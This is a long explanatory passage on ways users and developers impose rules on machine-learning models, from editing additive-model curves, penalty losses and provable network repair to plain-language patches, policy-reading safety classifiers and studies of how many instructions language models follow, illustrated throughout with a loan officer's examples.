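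The set can also show whether a strange feature of a curve deserves attention. Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 good models for predicting deaths in intensive care. A sudden drop in one curve appeared in 7,012 of them, and in some of the others the curve jumped upwards instead. Very few patients fell in the bin where this happened, so the data hardly constrained the curve's value there. A user could smooth out the drop with little effect on accuracy.

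This method is much less suitable for the asthma pattern. It defines a good model by its fit to the existing records, in which asthma appears protective, so the limit on loss could exclude the model the hospital needs. The software may also change other curves to stay within the limit, and could move the rejected pattern into a correlated feature. GAM Changer, by contrast, makes whatever edit the user requests, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it can't guarantee the model will still perform well. Users need that freedom if they distrust the data, but choosing from the set is safer if they only dislike the shape of a curve.

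Newer tools extend the idea beyond additive models. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) adds a dashboard to software that automatically trains many kinds of model. The dashboard shows how much the good models' predictions vary for each case. A lender could use it to find applicants who would get a loan under one good model but not another, and refer them to a loan officer.

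## Training a neural network to obey a constraint

A neural network has no separate age curve for an officer to redraw, but a developer can still influence what it learns through its training objective. This method also handles constraints that don't fit the if-then form, such as "the chance of approval should never fall as income rises".

### Adding a penalty to the loss

The most common method adds a penalty for breaking the rule:

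total loss = data loss + λ × rule violation.

The data loss measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. The rule violation is zero when the network follows the rule and grows as the network departs from it. The developer chooses the weight λ.

Take the 200 past applicants who satisfy the officer's clause, of whom the lender approved 80 and rejected 120. Suppose the developer keeps those old labels and adds a penalty of −log *p* for each of the 200, where *p* is the predicted chance of approval. If the network gives all 200 the same *p*, and the data loss is the usual one (−log of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label), training settles at

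*p* = (0.4 + λ) / (1 + λ).

| Weight λ | Predicted chance of approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | Reject |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | Reject |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | On the boundary |
| 1 | 0.70 | Approve |
| 10 | 0.95 | Approve |

The rule overrides the old labels only when λ is above 0.2. No finite λ brings *p* to 1, so the rule remains a soft constraint. A real network uses the same parameters for these 200 applicants as for everyone else, so a large λ will also raise the chances of some people the rule doesn't cover.

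*Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (Seo, Arık and colleagues, 2021) lists three limits of this method. The developer has to fix λ before training, can't adjust it later if new cases differ from the training data, and needs a measure of violation that changes smoothly with the network's weights. The measure has to be smooth because training works by following slopes, and a yes-or-no check doesn't have one.

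Users rarely write the constraints in this line of research. In the survey by Teso and colleagues, all three methods that let a user edit rules either change the data or adjust the output, and none adds a penalty. The evidence on penalties comes mainly from constraints that researchers chose.

### The semantic loss

Some constraints link several outputs, and then it is less obvious how to measure a violation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat each output as the probability that some statement is true. They calculate the chance that independent random draws with those probabilities would satisfy the constraint, and take the negative logarithm:

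*L*(α, *p*) = −log Σ<sub>*x* ⊨ α</sub> Π<sub>*i*: *x<sub>i</sub>* true</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* × Π<sub>*i*: *x<sub>i</sub>* false</sub> (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*).

The sum runs over every combination *x* of true and false that satisfies the constraint α. Suppose a network outputs 0.7 for "approve" and 0.6 for "reject", and the constraint is that exactly one of them must be true.

| Combination | Probability | Satisfies the constraint |
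|---|---|---|
| Approve only | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | Yes |
| Reject only | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Yes |
| Both | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | No |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | No |

The constraint holds with probability 0.46, so the loss is −ln 0.46 = 0.78. If training moves the outputs to 0.9 and 0.2, the probability rises to 0.74 and the loss falls to 0.30. Outputs of 0.2 and 0.9 would give the same loss, so the penalty trains the network to make a clear decision, but only the labels can train it to make the correct one.

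When the constraint concerns a single statement, the formula reduces to −log *p*, the ordinary loss for a label. For the officer's rule, a semantic penalty therefore has the same effect as adding a copy of each covered application with the label "approve". The penalty is more useful when a constraint links several outputs or when the lender has many unlabeled applications.

Another advantage is that the loss depends only on what the constraint means, not how it is written. Some simpler penalties replace "and" with multiplication, so stating the same condition twice turns a value of 0.7 into 0.49. Xu and colleagues tried to build a competing penalty from fuzzy logic with two encodings of the exactly-one constraint, but could not get a useful training signal from either.

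This method can require a lot of computation, because *n* statements have 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations of true and false. Xu and colleagues first compile the constraint into a circuit of additions and multiplications, after which each calculation takes time proportional to the circuit's size. For some constraints, though, building the circuit is itself a hard problem.

In their experiments, the penalty helped most when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, the constraint that each image shows exactly one digit raised accuracy from 78.46 to 98.38 per cent. With every image labelled, it made almost no difference. A harder test asked a network for the shortest path between two points on a small grid with some connections missing:

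| Result on test grids | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Output is a valid path | 6.99% | 69.89% |
| Whole answer correct | 5.62% | 28.51% |
| Individual connections correct | 85.91% | 83.14% |

That is a tenfold improvement in valid paths, but three in ten answers still violate a constraint that is true by definition. A lender could not accept that violation rate for a legal requirement.

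### Setting the strength after training

Seo and colleagues designed DeepCTRL so that a user can change a rule's influence without retraining. The network has two encoders, each of which turns a case into a list of internal numbers. One learns from the labels and the other from the rule. A strength α between 0 and 1 multiplies the rule encoder's numbers, 1 − α multiplies the data encoder's, and a final block makes a prediction from both lists. Throughout training the software keeps drawing new values of α, mostly near 0 or 1, and minimises

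α × rule loss + ρ(1 − α) × data loss,

where ρ keeps the two losses on a similar scale. The network thus learns to predict at every strength, and the user picks one afterwards.

DeepCTRL can also use rules that are not smooth. For a rule such as "the chance of approval is higher above age 26", the software would copy a 25-year-old applicant, set the copy's age to 27 and penalise the network if it predicted a lower chance for the copy than for the original. This teaches the network the direction of the effect without requiring it to approve anyone.

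In one test, Seo and colleagues applied DeepCTRL to a double pendulum with friction, whose energy can't increase. They chose α so that more than 90 per cent of predictions obeyed this law on validation data, and 80.2 per cent then obeyed it on the test data. With a fixed penalty tuned to the same target, the test figure was 71.6 per cent. A user who sets α for 90 per cent compliance on validation data may therefore get only about 80 per cent on new data.

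A test on 70,000 patient records is closer to the lender's change of policy. The rule was that the risk of heart disease rises with blood pressure. Seo and colleagues trained the network on a mix of patients for whom the rule was no help, and any use of the rule increased the error on similar patients. When they applied the same network to a group that mostly followed the rule, the error fell steadily as they raised α. They had sorted patients into these groups by whether their outcomes fitted the rule, so the shift was much neater than one a lender would see.

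The rule can also be wrong. In a sales forecasting test, the rule was that higher prices reduce sales. An ordinary network predicted better than DeepCTRL for products whose sales responded only weakly to price. When Seo and colleagues applied a trained network to products whose sales rose with price, it predicted best with the rule's strength set to zero. An officer could test a rule of thumb by comparing strengths in this way, provided the lender has enough outcomes. But the strength can be adjusted only for a rule that was part of the training, so every new rule requires retraining the network.

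### Output layers that rule out violations

A developer can also build the network so that it has no way to break the constraint. The most familiar case is softmax, a standard last layer that converts raw scores *z* into probabilities:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = *e*<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*</sup>.

Softmax outputs always add up to 1, so "approve" and "reject" can't be 0.7 and 0.6 at the same time. Xu and colleagues note that softmax enforces the same exclusivity as their exactly-one constraint.

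For other constraints, a layer can discard the forbidden combinations and rescale the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. In the example above, the permitted combinations have probabilities of 0.28 and 0.18, which become 0.61 and 0.39. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed et al., 2022) builds this rescaling into the network. For the income constraint, a developer can make every weight on the route from income to the output the square of a trainable number. The weights then can't be negative, so if the activation functions never decrease, the chance of approval can't fall as income rises.

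The officer's rule fits this approach too. The last layer could output 0.5 + 0.5*p* for covered applicants, which guarantees their approval at a cut-off of 0.5, and *p* for everyone else. The decisions match those of a plain override, but the network's other weights can adjust to the layer during training. If the training data keep the old labels, training would push *p* towards zero for the covered group, leaving them all barely approved with probabilities that mean very little.

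### Turning a user's rules into a network

Training can also start from the user's rules. Around 1990, Towell and Shavlik did this with KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural network), which writes rules into a network's starting weights and then trains the network on data. A rule with two conditions becomes a neuron that acts like an "and" but can still be adjusted by training. The neuron receives a 1 or 0 for each condition, multiplies each by 4, subtracts 6 from the total and applies the S-shaped function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>). The output is σ(2) = 0.88 if both conditions hold and σ(−2) = 0.12 if only one holds.

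*Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier, 1990) tested the idea on 106 stretches of DNA. Half were promoters, the sites where a cell begins copying a gene. Rules from the biological literature recognised none of the promoters. A network that started from those rules made 4 errors, and an ordinary network made 8. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that rules too strict to use alone can still give training a good starting point.

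CoExplain, Chen and colleagues' rule editor, does the same with a user's decision tree. Each question in the tree becomes a pair of neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no". For "age > 26" these are σ(age − 26) and σ(26 − age), so training can adjust the threshold. To combine two answers *p* and *q* along a branch, the network computes max(0, *p* + *q* − 1). It then adds the values of the branches that lead to the same class and caps the total at 1.

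Chen and colleagues describe this conversion as exact. It is exact for sharp yes-or-no tests, but with the smooth function, the network's decision can differ from the tree's near a threshold. Suppose a tree approves people whose age is over 26 and whose income, in thousands, is over 50. Someone aged 26 and a half who earns 50,500 passes both tests, and each "yes" neuron outputs 0.62. The formulas give 0.24 for "approve" and 0.38 for "reject", so the network rejects an applicant the tree approves. A steeper function would narrow the range where this happens.

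Users then choose how much training may change the model. In the cautious mode, the software freezes everything except the thresholds, so the tree keeps its shape but a threshold of 26 might become 27.5. Users can also lock a threshold, which freezes its two neurons. Our loan officer should lock the age threshold, because training on the old records would move it back towards 30.

The bolder mode frees all the weights, including spare neurons that start at zero, and the tree can gain, lose or reorder questions. Its loss has three parts:

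loss = data loss + λ<sub>b</sub> × behaviour loss + λ<sub>t</sub> × tree-shape loss.

After each batch of training, the software fits a fresh surrogate tree to the network. The behaviour loss compares that tree's predictions with those of the user's tree. The tree-shape loss measures how many insertions, deletions and changes are needed to turn one tree into the other. Because this count has no gradient that training can use, a helper model estimates it from the network's weights. Users set λ<sub>b</sub> and λ<sub>t</sub> with two sliders.

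Chen and colleagues think freezing whole rules is too restrictive in this mode, so they instead raise the penalty for changing the rules a user wants to keep. A protected rule is therefore a soft constraint again, and training can still change it. A tree for dozens of features would also be much harder to read and to keep close to the user's version than the small trees in their experiment.

### Repairing a network with a proof

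A penalty acts on the cases in the training data. The officer's clause describes a region of feature space, with endless possible applicants whom the lender has never met. Provable repair changes a trained network so that the constraint holds at every point of a stated region:

minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖ subject to *N*(*x*; θ′) ∈ *Q* for every *x* in *P*.

Here θ and θ′ are the old and new parameters, *P* is the region and *Q* is the set of permitted outputs. For the officer, *P* would be everyone over 26 with a master's degree and an income above 50,000, up to some maximum age and income, and *Q* would be "approve".

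*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) relies on many networks being piecewise linear, which means that feature space divides into pieces and the output is a linear function within each one. If the constraint holds at every corner of a piece, it holds throughout the piece, so the software only has to repair the corners. However, a piece can have too many corners for this to be practical, since a box in a 20-dimensional feature space has more than a million.

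Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024), use bounds instead of listing corners. Suppose age ranges from 27 to 65 and its new weight, *w*, is unknown. Age then contributes at most the larger of 27*w* and 65*w* to the score, and at least the smaller. Both expressions are linear in *w*. The software passes such bounds from layer to layer, which turns the repair into a linear program, a kind of problem that standard solvers handle quickly.

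On benchmarks from a competition for verification software, the method succeeded on all 423 tasks that involved a single property, and took at most 45 seconds on each. Two alternatives, which edited a network repeatedly until it passed a verifier, solved 185 and 117 of the tasks. These benchmarks had no data for measuring accuracy. In separate tests on images, Tao and Thakur repaired two networks, each on 50 images it had misclassified. Accuracy fell from 79.24 to 75.25 per cent in one network and from 28.85 to 28.16 per cent in the other.

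The smallest change to the parameters need not be the smallest change to the predictions. Suppose a tiny model computes

score = 0.1 × age + 0.3 × years in current job + 0 × master's degree

and approves scores of 5 or more. The lender wants a proof that it will approve everyone with a master's degree aged 27 or over. The worst case is a 27-year-old who has just changed jobs and scores 2.7. Two edits would fix this:

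| Edit | Size of change | Who else gains |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the weight on the degree from 0 to 2.3 | 2.3 | Younger people with the degree |
| Raise the weight on age from 0.1 to 0.185 | 0.085 | Everyone |

A solver that minimises the total change picks the edit to age because ages are large numbers. The proof is valid, but the repair is bad because the model now approves every applicant over 26, with or without a degree. Developers can reduce this risk by rescaling the features and adding cases whose predictions must stay the same.

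Loose limits on a network's output cause further unnecessary change. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small network whose lowest possible output is −1.8 by the simplest calculation. The output could reach −1.8 only if two neurons peaked together, which no input can cause, and the true minimum is −0.6. A repair based on −1.8 would correct for cases that can't occur. Ma and colleagues get tighter limits by tracking how the neurons depend on one another.

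A lender might well want a model whose decision does not change when only an applicant's gender, race or age changes. Their method addresses this constraint. They repaired networks for income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending data, using 100 cases from each data set. The proof covers everyone similar to those 100 cases. For everyone else the improvement is not proved, but it was large in tests. Across the full data sets, the share of people whose decision depended on the protected feature fell by 95.93 per cent on average, compared with 71.44 per cent for the best competing method. The constraint requires the same decision for similar applicants but does not specify which decision, so the solver may satisfy it by rejecting a whole group.

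The main obstacle is the size of the network and of the region the rule covers. Tao and Thakur handle large networks by editing only the last few layers. To keep the problem linear, they let the weights vary in the first of these layers and only the constants in the later ones. The regions in the image tests were tiny, with each pixel varying by at most one brightness level out of 255, whereas the officer's region spans decades of age and every possible job history. Guaranteeing the rule during training is even slower, and Tao and Thakur report that DeepSaDe, which calls a logic solver as it trains, can take 500 times as long as training with a penalty.

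For transformers, the networks behind modern language models, provable repair has mostly meant editing the final layer. A two-class classifier has too few weights there to satisfy a long list of corrections. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes one layer deeper, where there are far more weights to adjust. It approximates the effect of a change as linear, solves for the best change, and repeats, checking the result on the real network at the end. On two transformers, every repaired text was classified correctly, and every text on a list of cases to preserve kept its prediction. These guarantees cover only the listed texts and small disturbances to the network's internal representation of them, not a whole class of documents.

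A related method could help an officer who objects to how a model reaches its decisions. Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), constrain how strongly each part of an input influences the output. They edited language models with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters so that the influence of each word in 100 or 200 sentences matched that in a larger model. The edited models met every constraint, while models given ordinary further training met 30 to 67 per cent of them. Again, the guarantee covers only the listed sentences, whereas a rule such as *ignore the postcode* would need one that covers all applicants.

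An officer would also benefit from knowing how far a guarantee extends past the region it was written for. To measure this, *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) calculates a certified radius, the furthest the region can expand in every direction before a claim about what the edit removes or preserves stops holding.

### Guarantees from statistics

A lender may not need proof that a model obeys a constraint for every conceivable applicant. *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (Thomas et al., 2019) proposes Seldonian algorithms, which instead limit the chance of returning a model that breaks the constraint. The user states the constraint and an acceptable chance of failure δ. The algorithm trains a candidate model on one part of the data and uses the rest for a safety test. If the test can't establish with confidence 1 − δ that the candidate meets the constraint, the algorithm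 returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the officer will tolerate rejections for at most 10 per cent of the applicants a rule covers, with δ = 0.05. The safety data contain 200 such applicants and the candidate rejects 8, or 4 per cent. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives an upper limit on the true rate of

0.04 + √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 200)) = 0.127.

The limit exceeds 10 per cent, so the lender gets no model. With 2,000 covered applicants and the same 4 per cent, the limit would be 6.7 per cent and the candidate would pass. Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious limit here. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives a limit of about 7 per cent for 8 out of 200, so the candidate would pass under that method too. A developer who chooses the bound carelessly could reject a good model.

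This works for any kind of model, including a network too large for a proof. The guarantee applies to an average over people like those in the safety data. It no longer holds if a new policy attracts a different sort of applicant, or if the developer keeps testing new candidate models on the same safety data until one passes. A refusal leaves the lender with the old model, so someone has to decide in advance what will happen to applicants in the meantime.

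### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can satisfy a constraint in a way the constraint's author never intended. Suppose a network reads scanned documents and estimates a probability of 0.9 that the applicant has been bankrupt and 0.2 that the lender should reject. Under the semantic loss, the rule "IF bankrupt THEN reject" holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Training could increase this to 0.91 by raising the probability of rejection to 0.9, or to 0.92 by lowering the probability of bankruptcy to 0.1. The second change satisfies the rule by making the network worse at spotting bankruptcies. To address this problem, *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li et al., 2023) introduces extra trainable variables that represent how the network satisfies each constraint.

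A subtler fault can hide behind perfect decisions. Suppose the network detects missed payments and bankruptcy, and a fixed rule rejects anyone with either. The lender has labels for the final decisions but none for the two concepts. A network that confuses the concepts, reporting every bankruptcy as missed payments and the reverse, makes exactly the same decisions as a correct one. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. It does no harm until an officer edits the rule so that only bankruptcy leads to rejection:

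| Applicant's true history | Old rule, either network | New rule, correct concepts | New rule, swapped concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments only | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| Bankruptcy only | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| Both | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Neither | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The officer's edit is correct and easy to read, but it reverses the intended treatment of the two groups it was meant to separate. Testing on held-out data with the old labels could not have revealed the problem.

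*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato et al., 2023) gives a similar example from driving. A car should stop for a pedestrian or a red light, so a network can confuse the two and still stop whenever it should. An emergency vehicle that is allowed to pass red lights could drive at pedestrians if it reused the network's concepts. In the paper's experiments, networks that predicted the right labels had often learned the wrong concepts.

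The most dependable remedy is to label the concepts, which takes work. In the loan example, a handful of documents marked "bankruptcy" or "missed payments" would be enough to expose the swap. A second task that treats the concepts differently also helps, and decisions relabelled under the officer's new rule would provide one. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato et al., 2024) found that affected networks tend to be overconfident about their concepts. Its method trains several networks and encourages them to differ. The networks disagree where the data leave a concept's meaning open, so a lender could look for disagreement before letting anyone edit a rule that uses the concept.

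## Correcting language models with rules in plain language

An officer can give a language model a rule as an ordinary sentence, such as "If an applicant missed payments while in hospital, don't count them." The lender's table probably has no column for hospital stays, so no clause built from its features could express this rule. But an applicant may mention the stay in a covering letter, which a language model can read along with the rule. The officer also doesn't have to choose a threshold.

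In exchange, the officer loses control over exactly whom the rule covers. A database query can list everyone who satisfies "age > 26" before the rule takes effect. Whether the hospital rule covers someone who had a week of outpatient treatment depends on how the model interprets "in hospital", and the officer can find out only by running the model on real letters. A plain-language rule is also a soft rule, even if it contains the word "always", because the model may correctly classify an applicant as covered and still reject them.

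### Natural-language patches

In 2022, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, built a separate component for each of these two steps. Their patches have the form "If *c*, then *q*", for example "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". A gating head estimates the probability *g*(*x*, *c*) that the condition holds for a text *x*. An interpreter head makes a new prediction, *I*(*x*, *q*), from the text and the consequence together. The software then mixes this with the original model's prediction, *f*(*x*):

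patched prediction = *g*(*x*, *c*) × *I*(*x*, *q*) + (1 − *g*(*x*, *c*)) × *f*(*x*).

Suppose the model estimates the chance that a restaurant review is positive. With made-up values, the patch about "bomb" would work like this:

| Review | Original *f* | Gate *g* | Interpreter *I* | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tacos were the bomb | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Police found a bomb in the restaurant | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

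The patch reverses the first prediction and hardly affects the second. A simple search-and-replace that turned "bomb" into "good" would change both. If a patch names a label, as in "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative", the software uses that label instead of the interpreter's prediction. With several patches, it applies only the one with the highest *g*, so two patches can't combine.

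Murty and colleagues trained both heads on synthetic reviews generated from templates, and users could then add patches without further training. The templates included invented words such as "wug", which meant "good" in one example and "bad" in another, so the heads had to get the meaning from the patch. When the invented words were left out of training, accuracy on tests where the patch supplied essential information fell from 70.6 to 55.6 per cent.

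The main results, from a model called T5-large, are now of historical interest:

| Test | Patches | Original | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews that mention stars (accuracy) | 2 | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Yelp reviews with slang such as "bomb" (accuracy) | 6 | 89.1 | 93.2 |
| Clothing reviews (accuracy) | 2 | 89.6 | 90.1 |
| Whether two people are married (F1) | 7 | 65.5 | 72.9 |

The researchers wrote these patches themselves after reading 10 to 20 of the model's errors. For the marriage task, the errors came from the test data, which probably inflates the result. Ordinary retraining needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the patches on the marriage task and on the reviews that mention stars. It needed only 16 for slang, but the retrained model did worse on sentences that used the slang words literally.

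The marriage patches also show that testing rules one at a time can be misleading. Six of the seven lowered the F1 score when used alone, one to 49.4, yet all seven together raised it. The gating head often gave a patch too high a probability, so a patch used alone changed the output on unrelated cases. When all seven were available, a more suitable patch usually had a higher *g* and was applied instead.

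Murty and colleagues also tried inserting the patch into T5's input. In one test, this changed more than a third of the predictions that the patch should not have affected, and the largest models of the time had similar trouble. Later models follow inserted rules much better, so developers now usually put the rule in the input and skip the separate heads. The model still has to determine whether the rule applies and what follows from it, but the user has no separate *g* to inspect when something goes wrong.

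### Classifiers that read a policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two language models that classify text according to a policy the user supplies. Each model reads the policy and the text, writes out its reasoning and gives a label. Users can change the classifier by editing the policy, which takes hours instead of weeks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

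OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports a test in which models applied several policies at once to each text and passed only if they labelled it correctly under every policy. The larger model passed on 46.3 per cent of texts and the smaller one on 43.6 per cent. The general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2 per cent, and a reasoning classifier that OpenAI uses internally scored 52.2 per cent. These scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies. A model that is right 93 per cent of the time on each of ten policies would pass on all ten only about half the time, if its errors were independent. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies the models applied to each text. On ToxicChat, a public benchmark with a single short policy, the larger and smaller models both had F1 scores of about 0.79.

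OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. Such a classifier is also much cheaper to run. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its internal reasoning model should examine, and Maginative reports that safety reasoning took up to 16 per cent of the company's total computing power in some recent launches. The cost is more manageable for a small forum because the smaller model fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, as TechInformed notes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for uses where explaining a label matters more than producing it quickly. The explanations call for some caution because they can include policy language that isn't in the user's policy.

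*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) set a harder test. It gave models 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three versions of a policy, and asked them to list every rule the chatbot had broken. The simplest version had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditional rules, bringing the total to about 29. The third had a similar structure but used invented concepts, so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew about safety. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which the list was exactly right.

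| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| Larger gpt-oss-safeguard, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Larger gpt-oss-safeguard, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Asking about one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score on policies with exceptions from 2.0 to 42.3 per cent, but checking 29 rules this way takes 29 separate runs. The researchers had also gathered the relevant parts of the policy for each rule beforehand, which an ordinary user would have to do by hand.

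When rules were independent, models often matched keywords without checking who was speaking or whether the speaker agreed. GPT-5.5 sometimes attributed a claim to the chatbot when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. When policies had exceptions, a common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled it, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and other models chose the correct labels by majority vote. Human experts agreed with more than 90 per cent of the labels they sampled. That is good agreement for single labels, but exact matching requires all 16 labels for a conversation to match. If 2 per cent of the labels were wrong, a perfect judge would match all 16 for only 72 per cent of conversations. The low scores therefore overstate how badly the models read policies, though label errors can't explain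 the sharp fall in scores when Zhang and colleagues added exceptions.

The same policy can also have opposite effects on different models. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models that plan responses to security incidents, with and without a written policy in the input. Across 200 incidents, the policy slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 but greatly increased them for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the violations involved actions that needed approval, and a software check that removed such actions reduced the risk without leaving more of the work undone. A lender could similarly have a language model read the letters, then enforce any legal requirement with a plain override. The lender should also retest its plain-language rules whenever it changes models.

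### Labels, rules and prompts compared

Researchers wrote the rules in most of these tests, or had a model write them. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, studied real users instead. They recruited 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates at two American universities, and asked them to imagine that their videos about gun control had gone viral. Each participant marked 100 real YouTube comments as "keep" or "remove", which gave the researchers a personal answer key. They then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order, building a filter to match their own preferences:

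- The labelling tool asked for more "keep" and "remove" decisions, chose the comments it was least sure about, and trained a small classifier on the answers.
- The rule tool removed comments that contained chosen phrases, with optional exceptions, and suggested synonyms and spelling variants.
- The prompt tool passed descriptions of unwanted comments to GPT-4, along with any examples the participant added.

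Prompts gave the best F1 scores, 0.105 higher on average than rules and 0.141 higher than labels. Participants were also quickest with prompts, reaching 95 per cent of their best F1 score in about five minutes. They looked at 53 comments on average with prompts, compared with 127 with rules and 133 with labels.

But the three tools didn't differ significantly in accuracy. The advantage of prompts came from recall, which was 0.232 higher than with rules. The average participant wanted to remove 35 of the 100 comments, so prompts caught about eight more unwanted comments. Since accuracy was similar, they must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. Whether that is an improvement depends on the user. One participant preferred a filter that was too broad because there would always be more to read, while another wanted to keep seeing views they found infuriating.

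Participants found it hard to improve their prompts after the first few minutes. They tended to add new categories of unwanted comment instead of making existing descriptions more precise, which they found harder. One couldn't get the model to distinguish threats from comments that merely used "shoot" or "kill". Another wanted to remove serious attacks on people and allow mild insults, but the model treated them alike. A third never worked out why a filter for harmful descriptions had removed "Jessica is the best". Some pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the filter let that same comment through.

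Several people responded by making their prompts more like the other tools. They listed specific insults, hoping the model would catch misspellings without generalising further, or added more examples. At the end, participants showed no significant preference for which tool they would use in real life. They found labels easiest when they knew what they disliked but couldn't describe it, and rules easiest for a specific topic or event. Prompts suited general preferences they could put into words.

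The prompt tool used a 2023 GPT-4 model. A current model would probably misread fewer comments, but users would still have trouble writing rules that describe their preferences precisely.

### A rule that removes too much

Suppose the owner of a video channel about local politics is worried about threats and writes the rule "Remove comments that contain threats or violent language." After seeing what it removes, the owner changes it to "Remove comments in which the writer threatens to hurt someone. Keep comments that mention or report violence." A model might apply the two versions like this:

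| Comment | Owner wants | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Come to the next meeting and I'll break your jaw. | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| The council killed the bike lane again. | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| My cousin was shot on that street. Please fix the lights. | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| Somebody here told me "I'll find you". Can you ban them? | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| Remember what happened to the last mayor who tried this. | Remove | Remove | Keep |

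The first wording leads to three mistakes with different causes. The comment about the bike lane uses a figure of speech, which a better model should recognise. The comment about the cousin does describe violence, so a model that removes it is following the rule as written, and a better model might remove it even more reliably. The quoted threat falls between these two cases, because the comment contains a threat that its writer isn't making. The second wording fixes all three mistakes by describing what the writer is doing instead of what the comment contains.

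However, the new exception also covers the last comment, which mentions violence to frighten someone. The owner could add "unless the writer is using it to intimidate", though each addition gives the model another judgement to make.

Now suppose the channel has 1,000 comments, of which 20 are threats and 80 mention violence harmlessly. The first wording removes all 20 threats and 60 of the harmless comments. The second removes 16 threats and 4 of those 60 harmless comments:

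| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Comments removed | 80 | 20 |
| Precision | 25% | 80% |
| Recall | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 99.2% |

All the figures except recall improve. An owner who checks only the removed comments will see the mistakes drop from 60 to 4 and won't notice the four threats that now get through. Reading the comments whose treatment changed would be a better check, since there are only 60 and they include the four threats.

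### How many rules a model can follow

As users add rules, a model may start to miss some of them. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced the IFScale benchmark to measure this. A model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words, and the benchmark counts how many appear. The best of 20 models included 68 per cent of the words when there were 500. Some models were nearly perfect up to about 150 words and then declined, while others lost accuracy steadily or almost at once. Models were most likely to favour words near the start of the list when it had 150 to 200 entries.

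Those scores are out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* repeated the test in May 2026 and found that newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99 per cent up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750 words. Arize sells software for monitoring language models, but its results for three older models closely matched the original ones. Arize warns that the test measures only whether models include words.

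Models do much worse with mixed rules than with instructions to include a word, which are about as simple as instructions can be. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules about length, paragraphs, opening and closing text, and required or forbidden words. With 80 rules, no model produced an answer that followed them all, whether the rules were formatted as a list, a table or prose. Moving the rules between the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

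Eliav counted answers that followed every rule, while IFScale counts individual instructions, and the two measures can diverge widely. Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found that when models write text, breaking one rule makes them hardly any more likely to break another. The chance of following all the rules is then roughly the product of the chances for each:

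| Chance of following each rule | All of 5 rules | All of 20 rules | All of 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 92% |

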